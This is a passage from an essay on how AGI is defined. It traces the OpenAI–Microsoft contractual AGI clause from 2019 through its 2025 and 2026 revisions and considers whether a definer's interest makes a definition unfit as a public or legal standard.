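Some definitions can be shown to be wrong. Ackermann's function refuted the proposal that the calculable functions are the primitive recursive ones, and a survey could show that someone is wrong about what most people mean by "AGI". Aguilera Briones allows for this by explaining that a low mark means a definition is bad at settling public claims, not that it "misdescribes intelligence". A definition could therefore get high marks throughout and still misdescribe intelligence.

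Results can also show that a definition is unfit for its purpose. Suppose ten trained panels applied the Charter's definition to the same machine with the same evidence, and five decided it was AGI. That would be a strong reason not to put the definition in a law, though it wouldn't make the definition false.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the rights Microsoft had bought from OpenAI depended on a definition of AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion to support its work on AGI (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The 36-page contract became public during the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It uses the Charter's definition almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition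 of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later explained that the six members of its non-profit board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences wouldn't cover such a system. So OpenAI had written the definition, and its own board could exclude its best technology from Microsoft's licences by deciding that it was AGI. The board had a duty to the non-profit's mission, which may have somewhat reassured the public, but perhaps reassured Microsoft less.

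The two companies seem to have actually agreed on a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report about an agreement they had made the year before. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so the agreement could have protected Microsoft's rights for a long time.

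As a contract term, the $100 billion threshold had a clear purpose. It was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. The companies could have written that condition without mentioning AGI. The threshold was also less exact than it looked, because a system might have the "ability" to generate $100 billion long before it had earned any of it.

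The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with other deals that depend on uncertain events. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date. Catastrophe bonds, which make investors bear the cost of a disaster, increasingly depend on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Wind speed is only a rough guide to the damage, but neither side can argue much about it. The Charter's definition, like a measure of the damage itself, is closer to what people care about but much harder to agree on.

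In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030, would end. But Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so declaring AGI would have less effect than it would have had in 2019.

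The announcement didn't name the panel's members or state the definition they would apply. In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but it didn't give the definition either. Altman had by then called AGI "not a super useful term" (The Decoder), although a great deal of money still depended on it.

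The companies revised their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has any function. The press is probably right about the payments, at least, since the announced terms no longer make them depend on how anyone defines AGI.

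Four months later, Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have led to a panel verdict ending OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. A remark at a press briefing might not have counted as a declaration, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely have worried about it. By September, Brockman could make the remark without putting those payments in question.

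### Whether an interest makes a definition incorrect

A definition can't be incorrect just because whoever proposed it stands to gain from it. If a professor with no money in AI had proposed the definition in OpenAI's Charter, word for word, it would fit ordinary usage just as well, and if it were applied in the same way, it would cover the same machines.

An author's stake in a definition can still make it unfit as a public standard. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people would distrust whatever its technical merits. The main reason for distrust is that somebody has to interpret the words. The Charter's "most economically valuable work" is vague whoever wrote it, but the vagueness is much more useful to a company that can choose its own interpretation than to a professor.

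Someone with an interest in the result may also apply a definition incorrectly. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI while its systems were still worse than people at most paid work, the decision would have been wrong by the Charter's definition. A football referee's decision can likewise be final but wrong, because the rules define a goal by where the ball went. If a contract instead defined AGI as whatever the board declared to be AGI, the board could never be wrong, but outsiders would learn nothing about the system from its declaration.

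Aguilera Briones applies the same scrutiny to the framework and admits that its success would help the author's career, but replies that someone who makes a meter wants people to use it and doesn't gain from any particular reading. This partly answers the worry. Aguilera Briones also concludes that governments need to be able to challenge imported definitions, which is close to the author's own field of research, so readers have some reason to check that claim carefully.

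Who should decide on a definition depends on its purpose. Two companies can define a word however they like in a contract that affects only them, and a forecaster can choose any definition as long as it stays fixed until the forecast date. Nobody needs to be in charge of a shared vocabulary. But laws and precautions affect people who had no part in writing the definition, so it matters a great deal to them who can interpret or revise it.

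Existing arrangements differ in how open they are to outsiders. Under OpenAI's safety framework, according to Aguilera Briones, the company's leaders make the final decisions with advice from an internal group. Anthropic's framework adds a public record of changes and the goal of independent outside review. ARC Prize designs its own tests but lets anyone enter. The 2025 panel was more independent than OpenAI's board, but the public could not read the full agreement or appeal a verdict.

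Many governments are in a weaker position than Microsoft was. Microsoft could renegotiate when the clause no longer suited it, whereas a country that had copied OpenAI's definition into its laws would have had no say when the companies changed their terms. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where nineteen countries produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 per cent of its investment in AI. These countries can't easily set global standards, but they could employ people who understand the assumptions behind an imported definition and can refuse revisions that don't suit local needs. This would surely be cheaper than buying computing power, as Aguilera Briones argues, though a small country's refusal may achieve little if all its suppliers follow the revised definition.
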